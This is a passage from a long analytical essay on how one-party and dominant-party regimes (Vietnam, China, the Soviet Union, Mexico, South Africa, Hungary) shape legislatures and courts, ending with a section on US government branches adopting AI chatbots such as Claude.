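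The evidence for the result in the two cities is weaker than for the rest of the experiment, as Malesky and colleagues acknowledge, because they assigned the pages at random but could not do the same with internet access. Wealth or some other feature of big cities might explain the result, although they controlled for several such features. They also found that delegates with a page were about 10% less likely to win another term in the 2011 election. Voters hardly seemed to respond to the pages. Most of the difference arose before the vote, when the authorities declined to renominate these delegates or put them in harder districts. James Anderson of the World Bank disputed the pessimistic conclusion in a reply, *Sunshine works*.

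*Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment, in which some Vietnamese delegates privately received information about citizens' views before a session in 2018. These delegates prepared more for the debate and were more likely to speak, though the evidence on what they said was mixed. Together, the two experiments suggest that delegates will pass on what people want if they know it, but that public exposure makes criticism riskier when the party controls nominations.

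### An arena for ministries

Party leaders also use assemblies to settle disputes among government agencies. Suppose the education ministry wants more money for schools and the finance ministry refuses. Neither can give the other orders, but if dozens of delegates propose higher school spending, the education ministry can present its request as a public demand. Lü, Liu and Li (2020), in *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, studied China's national assemblies from 1983 to 2007 and found that ministries built coalitions through delegates. On this account, the assemblies mattered because ministries used them in disputes within the government.

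The environment ministry, for example, wanted tough penalties in the revised Environmental Protection Law, and environmental groups and many experts supported it. Industrial firms backed the powerful economic planning agency, which argued for weaker rules for the sake of growth. When the Standing Committee circulated a weak draft, the ministry criticised it in an open letter, and law professors wrote their own. The committee's legal specialists eventually sided with the environmentalists, and the stricter law took effect in 2015, four years after work on it began.

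In April 2015 the Standing Committee also rejected a State Council package that would have changed 70 provisions in 26 laws at once. The Legislation Law allows such bundles only when the changes concern the same subject, and these ranged from business registration to prices. The legislature was making the executive follow the rules. Chen and Stepan think the party leadership supported this new assertiveness because it wanted a counterweight to slow and quarrelsome ministries.

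Disagreement inside the government can also stop a law without a vote. Truex found that 48% of Chinese laws do not pass within the period set in the official plan and about 12% take more than ten years, according to an abstract in NPC Observer's *Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018). Truex attributes the delays mainly to divisions within the ruling coalition, which sudden public attention can help overcome. Agencies that cannot veto a bill can therefore sometimes delay it for years, but only while the top leaders are undecided or have other priorities.

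The law on foreign non-governmental organisations turned out differently. Xi launched a campaign for national security in April 2014, and the Standing Committee added the bill to its plans the following year. Officials disagreed over whether the police or the civil affairs ministry should supervise foreign groups, and many local governments feared that harsh treatment would drive the groups and their money away. Several foreign ambassadors also objected. Opposition inside the government made little difference once Xi had chosen the goal, and in April 2016 the Standing Committee passed a restrictive law that gave the police the central role.

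### Suing officials

Chinese citizens have been able to sue government agencies since 1990, when the Administrative Litigation Law took effect. A farmer can ask a court to annul a county government's decision to take his land, and a company can ask it to annul an unlawful fine. The plaintiff has to challenge a particular act by a state agency. Party committees cannot be defendants, even though they often make the real decision.

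Plaintiffs who sue government agencies in China usually lose. In 2014, when the legislature was revising the law on these suits, the Chinese press reported that plaintiffs won outright in fewer than 10% of cases, down from about 30% a decade earlier. Win rates are hard to interpret, though. Many plaintiffs withdraw their suits, some because the agency has quietly given them what they wanted and others because officials have pressured them. Agencies may also settle their weakest cases, so that the courts are left with cases the agencies are likely to win. A low win rate therefore doesn't prove that judges always favour the government.

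The 2014 revision required courts to accept suits more readily. Chen and Stepan judged that it worked well in helping people and firms reverse decisions that harmed their economic interests. In December 2022 the Standing Committee began to consider another amendment, which some thought would make it harder to sue. Caixin Global's *China's Top Legislature Axes Controversial Amendment Over Litigation Against Government* (2023) reports that the committee dropped the proposal eight months later.

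Party leaders in Beijing have their own reasons to let people sue a county government. They cannot inspect every county, but residents will bring evidence of an abuse to court at their own expense. Political scientists compare this to a fire alarm, which saves the authorities from patrolling every street. Such a lawsuit protects the plaintiff, and party leaders also learn from it which local officials are breaking their rules.

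The legislature has a similar tool called recording and review, under which its Standing Committee checks whether local legislation and other lower-level rules comply with national law and the constitution. *Reining in Rogue Legislation* (2021) describes how activists used it to challenge two systems of detention, one of them for sex workers and their clients. The authorities have since abolished both. In 2024 the Standing Committee found a local document unconstitutional because it denied minimum welfare payments to anyone with a criminal record. Wei, who recounted the case to Table.Briefings, doubts that the committee would enforce freedom of speech as vigorously.

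These are real checks on lower officials, and they matter a good deal to the people they protect. But the power is exercised from the top down. Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 the Standing Committee removed Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the state's Central Military Commission, and another member of the commission. Zhang was one of the country's most senior generals, but Xi chairs the commission, so the vote can hardly have been a check on him.

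There is strong evidence that assemblies collect information and give agencies a place to bargain, and that both courts and assemblies help the centre control lower officials. The evidence that assemblies make the party more legitimate is weaker. Leaders use the NPC's televised annual session to advertise their plans, and Truex's surveys suggest that citizens think popular proposals are more likely to succeed unless they involve political reform. Neither point shows that people support the party more because the assembly exists. The fuel tax vote is a rare and partial example of an assembly checking the top leadership, and it delayed Zhu's law by only a few months.

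### Why control is never complete

The party needs all this help to supervise its own officials, so it does not fully control them. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic explanation in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of Chinese energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam. Their explanation later became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

In the Chinese system, a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. A dam needs the consent or cooperation of several ministries and of every province that will lose land or gain electricity. Any of them can delay the project by raising technical objections or failing to provide money. The top leaders could overrule them all, but they don't have the time or knowledge to do so on most questions, so they send the dispute back down and tell the ministries and provinces to agree.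 The dam's supporters therefore have to offer something to each body that could obstruct it.

Lieberthal and Oksenberg did not think this made China pluralist. The bargaining took place among officials, and a small group of leaders above them could end it whenever they cared enough. In 2009 the political scientist Andrew Mertha argued that journalists and activist groups had found ways to join the bargaining, as they later did over the environmental law.

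The model is less accurate in some respects under Xi. He moved coordination from the State Council to party commissions, and his anti-corruption campaign made obstruction more dangerous. Tsai's argument that leading small groups limit how far departments can bargain fits this period well. The law on foreign organisations also restricted some of the outsiders Mertha had in mind. But commissions can consider only a limited number of questions, and the 2015 clash with the State Council came more than two years after Xi took charge. Bargaining has probably shrunk most on the subjects Xi follows personally and survived better on matters such as food standards or local taxes.

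A second limit has survived centralisation, and may have become more serious. Leaders rely on reports from subordinates, who know that those reports will affect their careers. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, admitted that officials there had falsified fiscal figures for several years. The party controlled who could stand for seats in higher-level congresses, but Chen and Stepan report that 532 members of congresses in Liaoning had bought votes to enter them, and that 45 of these members were delegates to the NPC, the national legislature.

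Harsher discipline can make officials' reports less reliable, because an official who expects to lose everything over bad news has a much stronger reason to hide it than one who expects a reprimand. When a new coronavirus spread in Wuhan in the first weeks of 2020, local officials played down the danger. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to disclose information. His obedience to the centre delayed the warning to the public.

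Soviet leaders had the same trouble. For years officials in Uzbekistan billed Moscow for cotton that nobody had grown, and they shared the proceeds with people in Moscow who were supposed to check. Every body involved had party members bound by its discipline, but that discipline did little to help the leaders while the people who knew about the fraud also profited from it.

### Soviet assemblies from 1989 to 1991

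Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet party's general secretary in 1985, thought officials were obstructing his reforms and decided to make those officials face elections. Constitutional amendments in December 1988 created a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 members. The party, the trade unions and other official organisations chose a third of the members. Voters chose the rest in March 1989, and most districts had more than one candidate. Yuri Solovyov, the party leader in the Leningrad region, had no opponent but lost because most voters crossed out his name.

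Nearly nine in ten of the new deputies in the Congress belonged to the party, a higher share than in the old Supreme Soviet. But Gorbachev did not strictly enforce the party discipline that was meant to keep them in line, and some deputies had their own base of voters. Boris Yeltsin, for example, had won in Moscow by a landslide after losing his place in the party leadership. Within months he and others had formed an organised opposition group in the Congress, although party rules still banned factions.

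Television carried the first Soviet session in 1989 live to an enormous audience. Soviet deputies had better reason than Vietnamese delegates to expect that voters would reward them for speaking out. In Vietnam, publicity seems to have made delegates in the big cities more cautious, because the authorities decided who could stand for re-election.

The Congress chose some of its members to form a new Supreme Soviet, which met for much of the year. In the summer of 1989 its deputies questioned the prime minister's candidates for ministries and rejected several. The old Supreme Soviet had had the same power for half a century but approved whomever the party proposed. In October the government asked for a general ban on strikes, but the deputies agreed to one only in key industries.

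Deputies also began to investigate events themselves. In April 1989 soldiers broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, and about 20 people died. The Congress set up a commission under Anatoly Sobchak, a law professor from Leningrad. The commission questioned generals and party leaders and rejected much of the army's account. A year earlier the public would probably have heard only the army's side.

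Legal review developed more slowly. A new Committee for Constitutional Supervision started work in 1990, and that September it found that President Gorbachev had exceeded his powers with a decree on demonstrations in central Moscow. There was no earlier body to revive, because judges could not overrule the highest state bodies under the doctrine of unified state power.

### How the republics used their powers

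The republics made even greater use of powers that had long existed only on paper. The Soviet Union was formally a federation of 15 republics, each with its own constitution, supreme soviet and ministries. The party had held them together because each republic's leaders answered to Moscow through it, whatever the federal constitution said.

On 16 November 1988, Estonia's Supreme Soviet became the first republic legislature to declare that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones. Its deputies had been elected in 1985 under the old rules, with one candidate for each seat, so new elections cannot explain the change. But that summer the republic had got a new party leader who was sympathetic to the demand for sovereignty, and huge crowds were supporting it. Some deputies had surely wanted this for years, while others may have been following the local party as obediently as before, now that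 its position had changed.

The republics held competitive elections in early 1990, and Lithuania's new parliament declared independence on 11 March. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede but set out no procedure, and Lithuania's leaders did not rely on it. They argued instead that the Soviet Union had annexed their country illegally in 1940. Having a parliament with seats, staff and a recognised right to speak for Lithuania was more useful to them than the secession clause.

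Three days later the Congress in Moscow voted to end the party's guaranteed leading role under Article 6. In June the Russian republic, which had about half of the Soviet population, declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet laws. Yeltsin led its parliament and then won a popular election for its presidency in June 1991. Soviet and Russian bodies issued contradictory laws about taxes, banks and factories, and officials had to choose which to obey.

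On 19 August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, the prime minister and the heads of the army and the security police tried to seize power while Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea. Most of the cabinet went along with the plotters or kept quiet, and the chairman of the Supreme Soviet did not convene it for a week. Yeltsin and the Russian parliament resisted, declaring the takeover illegal from their own building while crowds gathered outside. Soldiers did not storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Yeltsin then suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

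### Offices, legal powers and people

Lithuania and Russia already had parliaments, so reformers did not have to create them in the middle of a crisis. A Russian official who wanted to defy the Soviet government could cite a Russian law passed by a body that everyone recognised, which made disobedience easier to justify and coordinate. If the party had abolished the republics' assemblies decades earlier and ruled through its own committees, its opponents would have had to create offices and agree on who held them before they could use any power.

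Some of these offices were nearly empty, though. Soviet ministries controlled most large industry on Russian territory, and Russia had no branch of the security police of its own until May 1991. Yeltsin's government had to acquire staff, files and money before it could use much of its legal authority.

Deputies also had to be capable of using their offices and legal powers. Sobchak knew how to question a witness, and many of the other active deputies were academics, lawyers or economists who had learned their professions under party rule. They had known about many of the system's faults for years and discussed them privately, so they could speak publicly as soon as it became less dangerous. They also no longer depended entirely on what a ministry chose to reveal, because newspapers had been publishing more since Gorbachev relaxed censorship.

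The laws that these bodies inherited gave sweeping powers to several organs without clear rules for resolving disputes between them, because the party had always settled those itself. Russia kept its Soviet-era constitution after 1991, with many amendments. Under it, the Congress could decide almost any question, while President Yeltsin claimed a popular mandate to govern. Their conflict lasted until October 1993, when Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building.

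## What happens when one party dominates an elected system for decades?

Mexicans, South Africans and Hungarians, unlike Soviet citizens, could have voted out their governing parties, but for many years they didn't. These parties had less power over officials than a communist party does, but more than an American majority party does. Each eventually lost its majority, so we can see how much long rule weakened checks and how much of the damage an election repaired.

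### Mexico under the PRI

Mexico's 1917 constitution separates powers much as the American one does, with a president, a two-chamber Congress and a Supreme Court. One party, founded in 1929 and called the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) since 1946, held the presidency until 2000. Its presidents picked their own successors, forced state governors to resign and got the constitution amended almost at will. The constitution allowed none of this, and in 1978 the jurist Jorge Carpizo called these powers "metaconstitutional".

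In *Political Sources of Presidencialismo in Mexico*, a chapter first printed in 1997, Weldon (2012) argued that these powers depended on four conditions. The system had to be presidential, one party had to control the presidency and both chambers of Congress, that party had to be disciplined, and the president had to be its acknowledged leader. If any condition failed, the president would have only the powers in the constitution, which did not include a general right to legislate by decree.

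The president did not always lead Mexico's ruling party. In the party's early years, its founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, ran it from outside the presidency. The party was disciplined and controlled Congress, but its members followed Calles, and President Pascual Ortiz Rubio resigned in 1932 after losing his support. The presidency and the party had the same leader only after President Lázaro Cárdenas broke with Calles in 1935 and expelled him from the country the next year.

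A 1933 amendment helped enforce party discipline by barring members of Congress from serving consecutive terms. Members couldn't keep their seats by pleasing voters, so they needed new jobs within a few years, and the president's party controlled nearly all the jobs. Supreme Court justices had life tenure from 1944, but presidents nominated them and sometimes moved them to political posts, which opened their seats for new nominees.

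In July 1997 the PRI lost its majority in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, winning 239 of the 500 seats. It kept the presidency and the Senate, and its members stayed loyal, so the only one of Weldon's conditions that clearly no longer held was unified government. Four opposition parties combined to run the chamber. Because that chamber alone approves federal spending, President Ernesto Zedillo had to bargain over every budget. In 1998 he asked Congress to take on 552 billion pesos of debt from a bank rescue, and the deputies ordered an audit. Congress approved a version of the rescue before the audit was finished.

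Zedillo's government then refused to give the deputies some records from Banco Unión, a failed bank whose owner had given money to the PRI. The deputies sued, and in August 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the president to hand the records over. The PRI had lost the presidential election seven weeks earlier, so the justices risked less than they would have a decade before. But the court could rule only because someone brought the case, and a chamber run by the PRI would not have sued a PRI president.

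The PRI itself had strengthened the court. A reform that Zedillo introduced in December 1994 replaced the 26 justices with 11 new ones and allowed a third of a chamber's members to challenge a law. The political scientist Jodi Finkel has described the reform as an insurance policy. A party that expects to lose elections has reason to want a court that can protect it in opposition.

### Morena and the elected judges

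Between 1997 and 2018, no Mexican president could count on majorities in both chambers. Andrés Manuel López Obrador won them in 2018 with his new party, Morena, and its allies. The Supreme Court then became his main obstacle. In 2023 it struck down his changes to electoral law and his transfer of the National Guard, a police force, to the army. In February 2024 he proposed a constitutional amendment to have voters elect all judges, which needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

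Morena's Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency that June, and the party's coalition took 364 of the 500 seats in the lower house with about 55% of the vote. The coalition was three votes short of two-thirds in the Senate. Two senators from a small left-wing party changed sides, and one from the conservative opposition provided the last vote in September.

The old court's one chance to respond came in November 2024, when seven of its 11 justices were ready to strike down part of the amendment, but they needed eight votes. Congress had just passed another amendment that barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments.

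Only about 13% of voters took part in the judicial election of June 2025. Committees appointed by the president and Congress, both under Morena's control, had selected most of the candidates. Before the vote, people handed out guides, known as *acordeones*, listing whom to choose. In *La Suprema Corte de la 4T*, a critical newspaper column, Sánchez Cano (2026) calls these guides the court's original sin because they matched the names that ended up on it. The match doesn't prove who organised the guides, but with thousands of unfamiliar candidates and so few voters, a printed list could easily decide the result.

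A year later, specialists quoted in Vanguardia's *Sale 4T ‘ganona’ con sus jueces* (2026) concluded that the reform had given the government control over the judiciary. Their most visible evidence was that the government had stopped losing major cases in the Supreme Court. It had won cases over its own reforms, frozen bank accounts and huge tax bills, some of them owed by businessmen who criticised it.

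The court's president, Hugo Aguilar Ortiz, defends its record. Mexico Solidarity Media's *Mexico's Federal Judiciary Reports 88% of Cases Resolved in One Year* (2026) gives his first-year figures of 13,231 case files resolved out of 15,051 and more than 4.7 billion pesos saved. He also named independence and greater openness to long-excluded groups among the court's achievements, according to Eje Central's *Hoy el pueblo manda en el Poder Judicial* (2026). Maza's *Corte destaca "fin de privilegios" y 88 % de asuntos resueltos* (2026) describes Sheinbaum walking from the National Palace to attend the anniversary ceremony.

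Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Some of the tax disputes had dragged on for years under the old court, and the government may have deserved to win them. But a high rate of resolved cases doesn't show who won or why. A ruling against Sheinbaum on something important to her would be much better evidence of independence, and the specialists could not point to one.

Mexico still has a presidential system, and it again has unified government and a disciplined ruling party. Weldon's last condition, that the president is the party's recognized leader, is less certain because López Obrador founded Morena and Sheinbaum inherited it. Congress has voted to restore the ban on consecutive terms for legislators from 2030. Mexico had relaxed the ban in the 2010s so that legislators would pay more attention to voters.

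### South Africa's deployed officials

In South Africa the National Assembly elects the president and can remove him by a majority vote. The African National Congress (ANC), which had led the struggle against apartheid, held a majority there from 1994 to 2024. Voters choose a party's list of candidates, and members who leave or are expelled from their party lose their seats. The ANC could therefore remove a legislator who defied its leadership without consulting voters.

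In the late 1990s the ANC adopted a policy of cadre deployment, under which a party committee recommends members for senior posts throughout the state. Party documents listed the army, the police, the civil service, the courts, state companies and the public broadcaster among the "levers of power" to bring under the party's influence. The policy resembles the nomenklatura, but the committee's recommendations have no legal force. Ministers have to follow the rules on public appointments, a rejected applicant can sue, and newspapers can report on the person who got the job.

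Parliament's weakness showed early. An opposition member chairs its public accounts committee by custom, as in Britain. In 2001 the committee was looking into bribery in a large arms purchase, and Andrew Feinstein, who led its ANC members, wanted a thorough inquiry. The ANC replaced him, and he resigned from Parliament that year. The committee still had an opposition chair, who could do little if most members would not cooperate.

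Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, was close to the Guptas, a family of businessmen who gained influence over ministerial appointments and over contracts at state companies such as Eskom, the electricity supplier. South Africans call this state capture. A commission led by Raymond Zondo, then deputy chief justice, began investigating it in 2018 and finished its report in 2022.

Zondo asked why Parliament had not acted sooner. It had the legal powers, since its committees could summon ministers, company directors and the Guptas. It also had enough information. In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him the finance ministry. But ANC members voted down opposition proposals for an inquiry, and committees began serious work only in mid-2017, after a huge leak of emails from the Guptas' companies.

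Zondo attributed the delay largely to party discipline. Members feared for their careers. Makhosi Khoza, an ANC member who called on Zuma to resign in 2017, lost her post as a committee chair within weeks. The commission recommended that Parliament consider protecting members who carry out oversight in good faith from losing their party membership, and so their seats. It also suggested considering an electoral system in which some members represent constituencies.

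Zondo was equally critical of cadre deployment, and found it unlawful for ministers to consider the committee's recommendations when they filled public service posts. The committee's minutes show that it even discussed candidates for judicial vacancies. But in 2024 the High Court in Pretoria refused the main opposition party's request to declare cadre deployment unconstitutional.

### The court that Zuma could not control

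Parliament's failure left much of the work to Thuli Madonsela, who as public protector investigated government misconduct independently. In 2014 she found that Zuma had benefited improperly from state-funded building at his home in Nkandla, including a swimming pool, and told him to repay part of the cost. The police minister reported that the pool was a reservoir for fighting fires, and the ANC majority in the Assembly accepted his report and cleared Zuma.

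Two opposition parties took the case to the Constitutional Court. In March 2016 the court ruled unanimously that Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution by ignoring Madonsela's findings, and that the Assembly had breached its own duties by excusing him. Mogoeng Mogoeng, whom Zuma had made chief justice, wrote the judgment. Within days of the ruling, however, ANC members defeated a motion to remove Zuma. He later repaid 7.8 million rand.

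In 2017 the court ruled that the Speaker could hold a vote of no confidence by secret ballot. The Speaker did so in August, and 177 members voted against Zuma. Opposition parties had 151 seats, so at least 26 ANC members must have joined them. That was far more dissent than in open votes, but not enough to remove him.

Zuma lost the presidency because of a dispute inside the ANC. Cyril Ramaphosa narrowly won the party leadership in December 2017, and two months later the party's executive told Zuma to resign. The court had helped make him a liability, but his party decided when he left. In 2021 the court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for refusing to testify to the Zondo commission.

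The court's independence probably owes much to how South Africa appoints its judges. Presidents fill most vacancies from a shortlist by the Judicial Service Commission, whose members include judges, lawyers and opposition politicians. Judges generally serve 12 years and cannot have a second term, so they don't need to please anyone to keep the job. Other bodies were less independent. In 2018 the Constitutional Court found that Zuma's government had unlawfully paid one chief prosecutor about 17 million rand to leave office, which also made his successor's appointment invalid.

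### South Africa without an ANC majority

In May 2024 the ANC won about 40% of the vote and 159 of the Assembly's 400 seats. Ramaphosa kept the presidency by forming a coalition with several smaller parties and the Democratic Alliance, which had been the main opposition.

The effect on Parliament was quick. In February 2025 the finance minister had to postpone his budget speech because coalition partners refused to accept a rise in value-added tax. He proposed a smaller rise, then dropped it in April after the Democratic Alliance challenged it in court. In July 2025 a senior police commander accused the police minister of protecting criminals, and within about three weeks the Assembly agreed to set up its own inquiry. By contrast, Parliament took more than a year to act on Jonas's statement in the Gupta affair.

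The rest of the state changed less. The ANC kept the presidency, most ministries and its policy of cadre deployment when it entered the coalition. Officials it had recommended over 30 years stayed when it lost its majority. Prosecutors have also been slow to convict the main figures in the Zondo report, partly because the prosecution service had lost skilled staff under Zuma.

### How Fidesz prepared for defeat

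In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. Parliament has only one chamber, and a two-thirds majority can rewrite the constitution. Fidesz adopted a new constitution in 2011 and amended it often. South Africa's ANC needed decades to fill the state with its members, but Fidesz could change the rules for a post and then choose a new person to hold it.

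Fidesz raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 15 and gave its majority control over nominations. It also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. The European Union's highest court found this unlawful in 2012, but others had already filled many of the leading posts. Fidesz also ended early the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised the changes.

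Long terms then kept the new officials in place. Péter Polt became chief prosecutor in 2010 and stayed until 2025, when Fidesz made him president of the Constitutional Court and gave his successor a nine-year term. Euronews' *Hungary appoints new prosecutor for anti-graft drive after Orbán fall* (2026) reports that critics accused prosecutors of shielding Orbán's inner circle.

Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, points out that officials' long terms were formally meant to give institutions stability. They can do that, but they protect officials from the next majority as well as the one that appointed them. Fidesz also required two-thirds majorities for laws in about 35 areas, including taxation and family policy, so a party could win an election with an ordinary majority and still be unable to change those laws.

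Fidesz's strongest protection was the Budget Council, a small body that could veto the state budget. If parliament had not passed a budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve parliament. Fidesz had chosen the president, and its appointees sat on the council. Together, the president and the council could have forced a new government into an early election without a vote in parliament.

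The Constitutional Court resisted for about three years. In 2010 it struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay, and Fidesz immediately took away most of the court's power to review financial laws. The court still annulled the new retirement age in 2012 and a voter registration law in January 2013. That March Fidesz amended the constitution again, limiting the court's review of amendments to whether parliament had followed the right procedure. Fidesz's nominees soon formed a majority of the judges.

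After that, most resistance came from bodies that Fidesz did not appoint. In 2019 the National Judicial Council, whose members were judges elected by other judges, asked parliament to dismiss Tünde Handó, who ran the courts' administration. Fidesz voted down the request and later made her a constitutional judge. European institutions had more power because they controlled money. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, lists releasing €16.4 billion in EU funds among the new government's priorities.

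### Hungary since April 2026

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats (eucrim, *Hungary*, 2026). The electoral system that had greatly helped Fidesz now helped Tisza. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, calculates that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, almost exactly as Fidesz had done in 2022.

Magyar asked President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, to resign. Sulyok refused and asked the Constitutional Court to interpret the constitution. Seven judges withdrew because they had a personal interest in the case, which left too few to decide it, according to ma.hu's *A köztársasági elnök tudomásul vette az alkotmánybírák döntését* (2026). So a court that Fidesz had filled could not help a president from the same party, at least for the time being.

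On 13 July parliament passed the 17th amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz and its ally refused to vote, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The amendment ended President Sulyok's term, which was due to run until 2029, and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which Polt had reached. It also abolished the Budget Council's veto and again let ordinary majorities decide on taxation, public finances and state assets.

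Some of these changes also limit the new government. Constitutional judges regained the right to choose their own president and to review tax and budget laws. Ordinary judges have more influence over who leads the courts. They may now also propose recalling those leaders (Heritage Foundation, 2026). The Heritage Foundation, which criticizes the package, worries mainly that the amendment will make it harder for Hungary to resist the EU.

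Human rights groups that had opposed Orbán for years objected to the method. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the lack of due process in removing the president and the head of the court. The government chose not to use the impeachment procedure already in the constitution, and the public had five days to comment on the draft. Human Rights Watch also compared the new age limit to the retirement rule Fidesz used to force out judges in 2011. Gizińska adds that any future government with two-thirds of the seats could use the same method against officials it dislikes.

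The government replied that officials Fidesz had chosen could have paralysed it. That was a reasonable fear about the Budget Council, but abolishing the council's veto dealt with it. The case for removing Sulyok is weaker because he could delay legislation and refer it to the court, but couldn't permanently defeat a majority able to amend the constitution.

Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to stop the amendment. On 17 August the court declined to consider its content, citing a restriction that Fidesz had written into the constitution in 2013. Zoltai (2026), in *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság, Baka András elfoglalhatja Magyarország köztársasági elnöki székét*, reports that the majority found the procedure correct and noted that Hungary's constitution has no unchangeable clauses. Five judges dissented, including Polt and Handó. Most of the judges who ruled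 against Fidesz had also been elected by a Fidesz parliament. One of them, Ildikó Marosi, agreed that the court had no power to intervene, but wrote that constitutional culture is the real limit on a two-thirds majority.

Tisza has since filled many of the vacancies. Parliament had already elected Pál Sonnevend, a constitutional lawyer who had advised two presidents, to the Constitutional Court by 138 votes to 6 (HVG, *Kicsoda Sonnevend Pál, az új alkotmánybíró?*, 2026). Critics said the rushed procedure resembled Orbán's (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). Parliament elected five more judges on 15 September, so this parliament has now chosen six of the court's 15 judges (Vajdaság MA, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*, 2026). In November the judges elected Sonnevend as their president for three years (Gábor, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság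 új elnökét*, 2026).

The chief prosecutor resigned after Magyar repeatedly called for the resignation, and Péter Fejes took over on 3 November. Tisza nominated Baka, the judge whose term Fidesz had cut short, for president. Baka has no obvious political ambitions, and his nomination suggests that Magyar wants a respected figure more than a loyal one.

Even so, the way Constitutional Court judges are selected has hardly changed. The Center for American Progress welcomes the reforms but notes that parliament still uses the old system, and it recommends open, merit-based nominations. The Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutional law, is due to adopt its opinion on Sulyok's removal at its 11–12 December session, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026). At the government's request, it will also answer questions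 about the planned new constitution.

### What lasted, and what an election restored

| | What the party controlled | Which body held out longest | Did losing an election restore checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRI in Mexico | Presidency, Congress, state governments and, through appointments, the courts | None for long, though the lower house recovered first | Yes, from 1997, before the party lost the presidency |
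| Morena in Mexico | Presidency, two-thirds of Congress and much influence over the choice of judges | The old Supreme Court, until 2025 | It has not lost yet |
| ANC in South Africa | Parliament, the cabinet and many senior posts in the state | The Constitutional Court, throughout | Quickly in Parliament, only partly elsewhere |
| Fidesz in Hungary | Parliament, the presidency, prosecutors, regulators and the highest courts | The Constitutional Court, until 2013, and then bodies it did not appoint | Only because the winner had two-thirds of the seats |

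Constitutional judges served 12-year terms in both South Africa and Hungary, so term length can't explain why South Africa's court ruled against the governing party for decades while Hungary's mostly stopped doing so within a few years. Hungary's governing majority chose the judges by itself, while South Africa's had to share the choice with others.

Courts also held out for as long as the governing party could not, or would not, change the constitution. Fidesz could change it from the beginning and restricted the court within months. Morena's coalition got the votes in 2024 and replaced the Supreme Court the next year. The ANC under Zuma was slightly short of two-thirds even after its best result, when it won 264 seats and needed 267. But the ANC had two-thirds after the 2004 election and left the court alone, so a majority large enough to change the constitution does not always lead to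 an attack on the court.

Courts remained a check on the dominant party longer than legislatures did, partly because a legislature needs a majority to act, while a court needs only a plaintiff and a few judges willing to resist. But legislatures could recover faster. Mexico's lower house and South Africa's Assembly became effective within months of an election because voters had replaced many of their members. Voters could not directly replace prosecutors, civil servants and judges, who stayed until their terms ended or somebody removed them.

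Hungary's new government removed them, but it could easily have lacked the votes. Changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the 199 seats, or 133, and if Tisza had won nine fewer seats it would have needed another party's support. Hungary might then have ended up like Poland, where the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years in power. The new coalition there had too few seats to override the president's veto, and it has struggled ever since to undo its predecessor's changes to the courts.

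Mexico may face the same difficulty later. The Supreme Court justices elected in 2025 have terms of eight to 14 years. If Morena loses the presidency in 2030, some could stay until 2039, and the new government would have to decide whether to wait for their terms to end or remove them, as Magyar removed Polt.

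## How could one AI system tie the branches together?

Fidesz needed about three years to bring Hungary's Constitutional Court under its control, and the ANC spent decades placing its members in senior posts. A software company can reach every branch of a government with a single offer. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys services for federal agencies, announced that the executive, Congress and the courts could all have Claude for $1. Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to answer questions and write documents.

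### What officials use now

The offer let Congress and the courts join only "pending their approval", and they had to buy through their own contracts. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a leaflet from the reseller, lists a price of $1 per organisation, restricts the deal to Anthropic's smaller models and gives an end date of 10 August 2026. In February 2026, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* described Claude as broadly available across all three branches, but every user it named was in the executive, including the health department, two national laboratories and NASA engineers who had planned a drive on Mars with Claude's help. GSA ended the deal that month because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It restored Anthropic's products in March after a court order, and the $1 price lapsed in August.

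Congress has mostly chosen other products. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, reports that both chambers let staff use Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but only the House allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use. Staff use these tools for speeches and letters, and also for work directly related to checking the executive. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write members' questions. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to a defence bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded".

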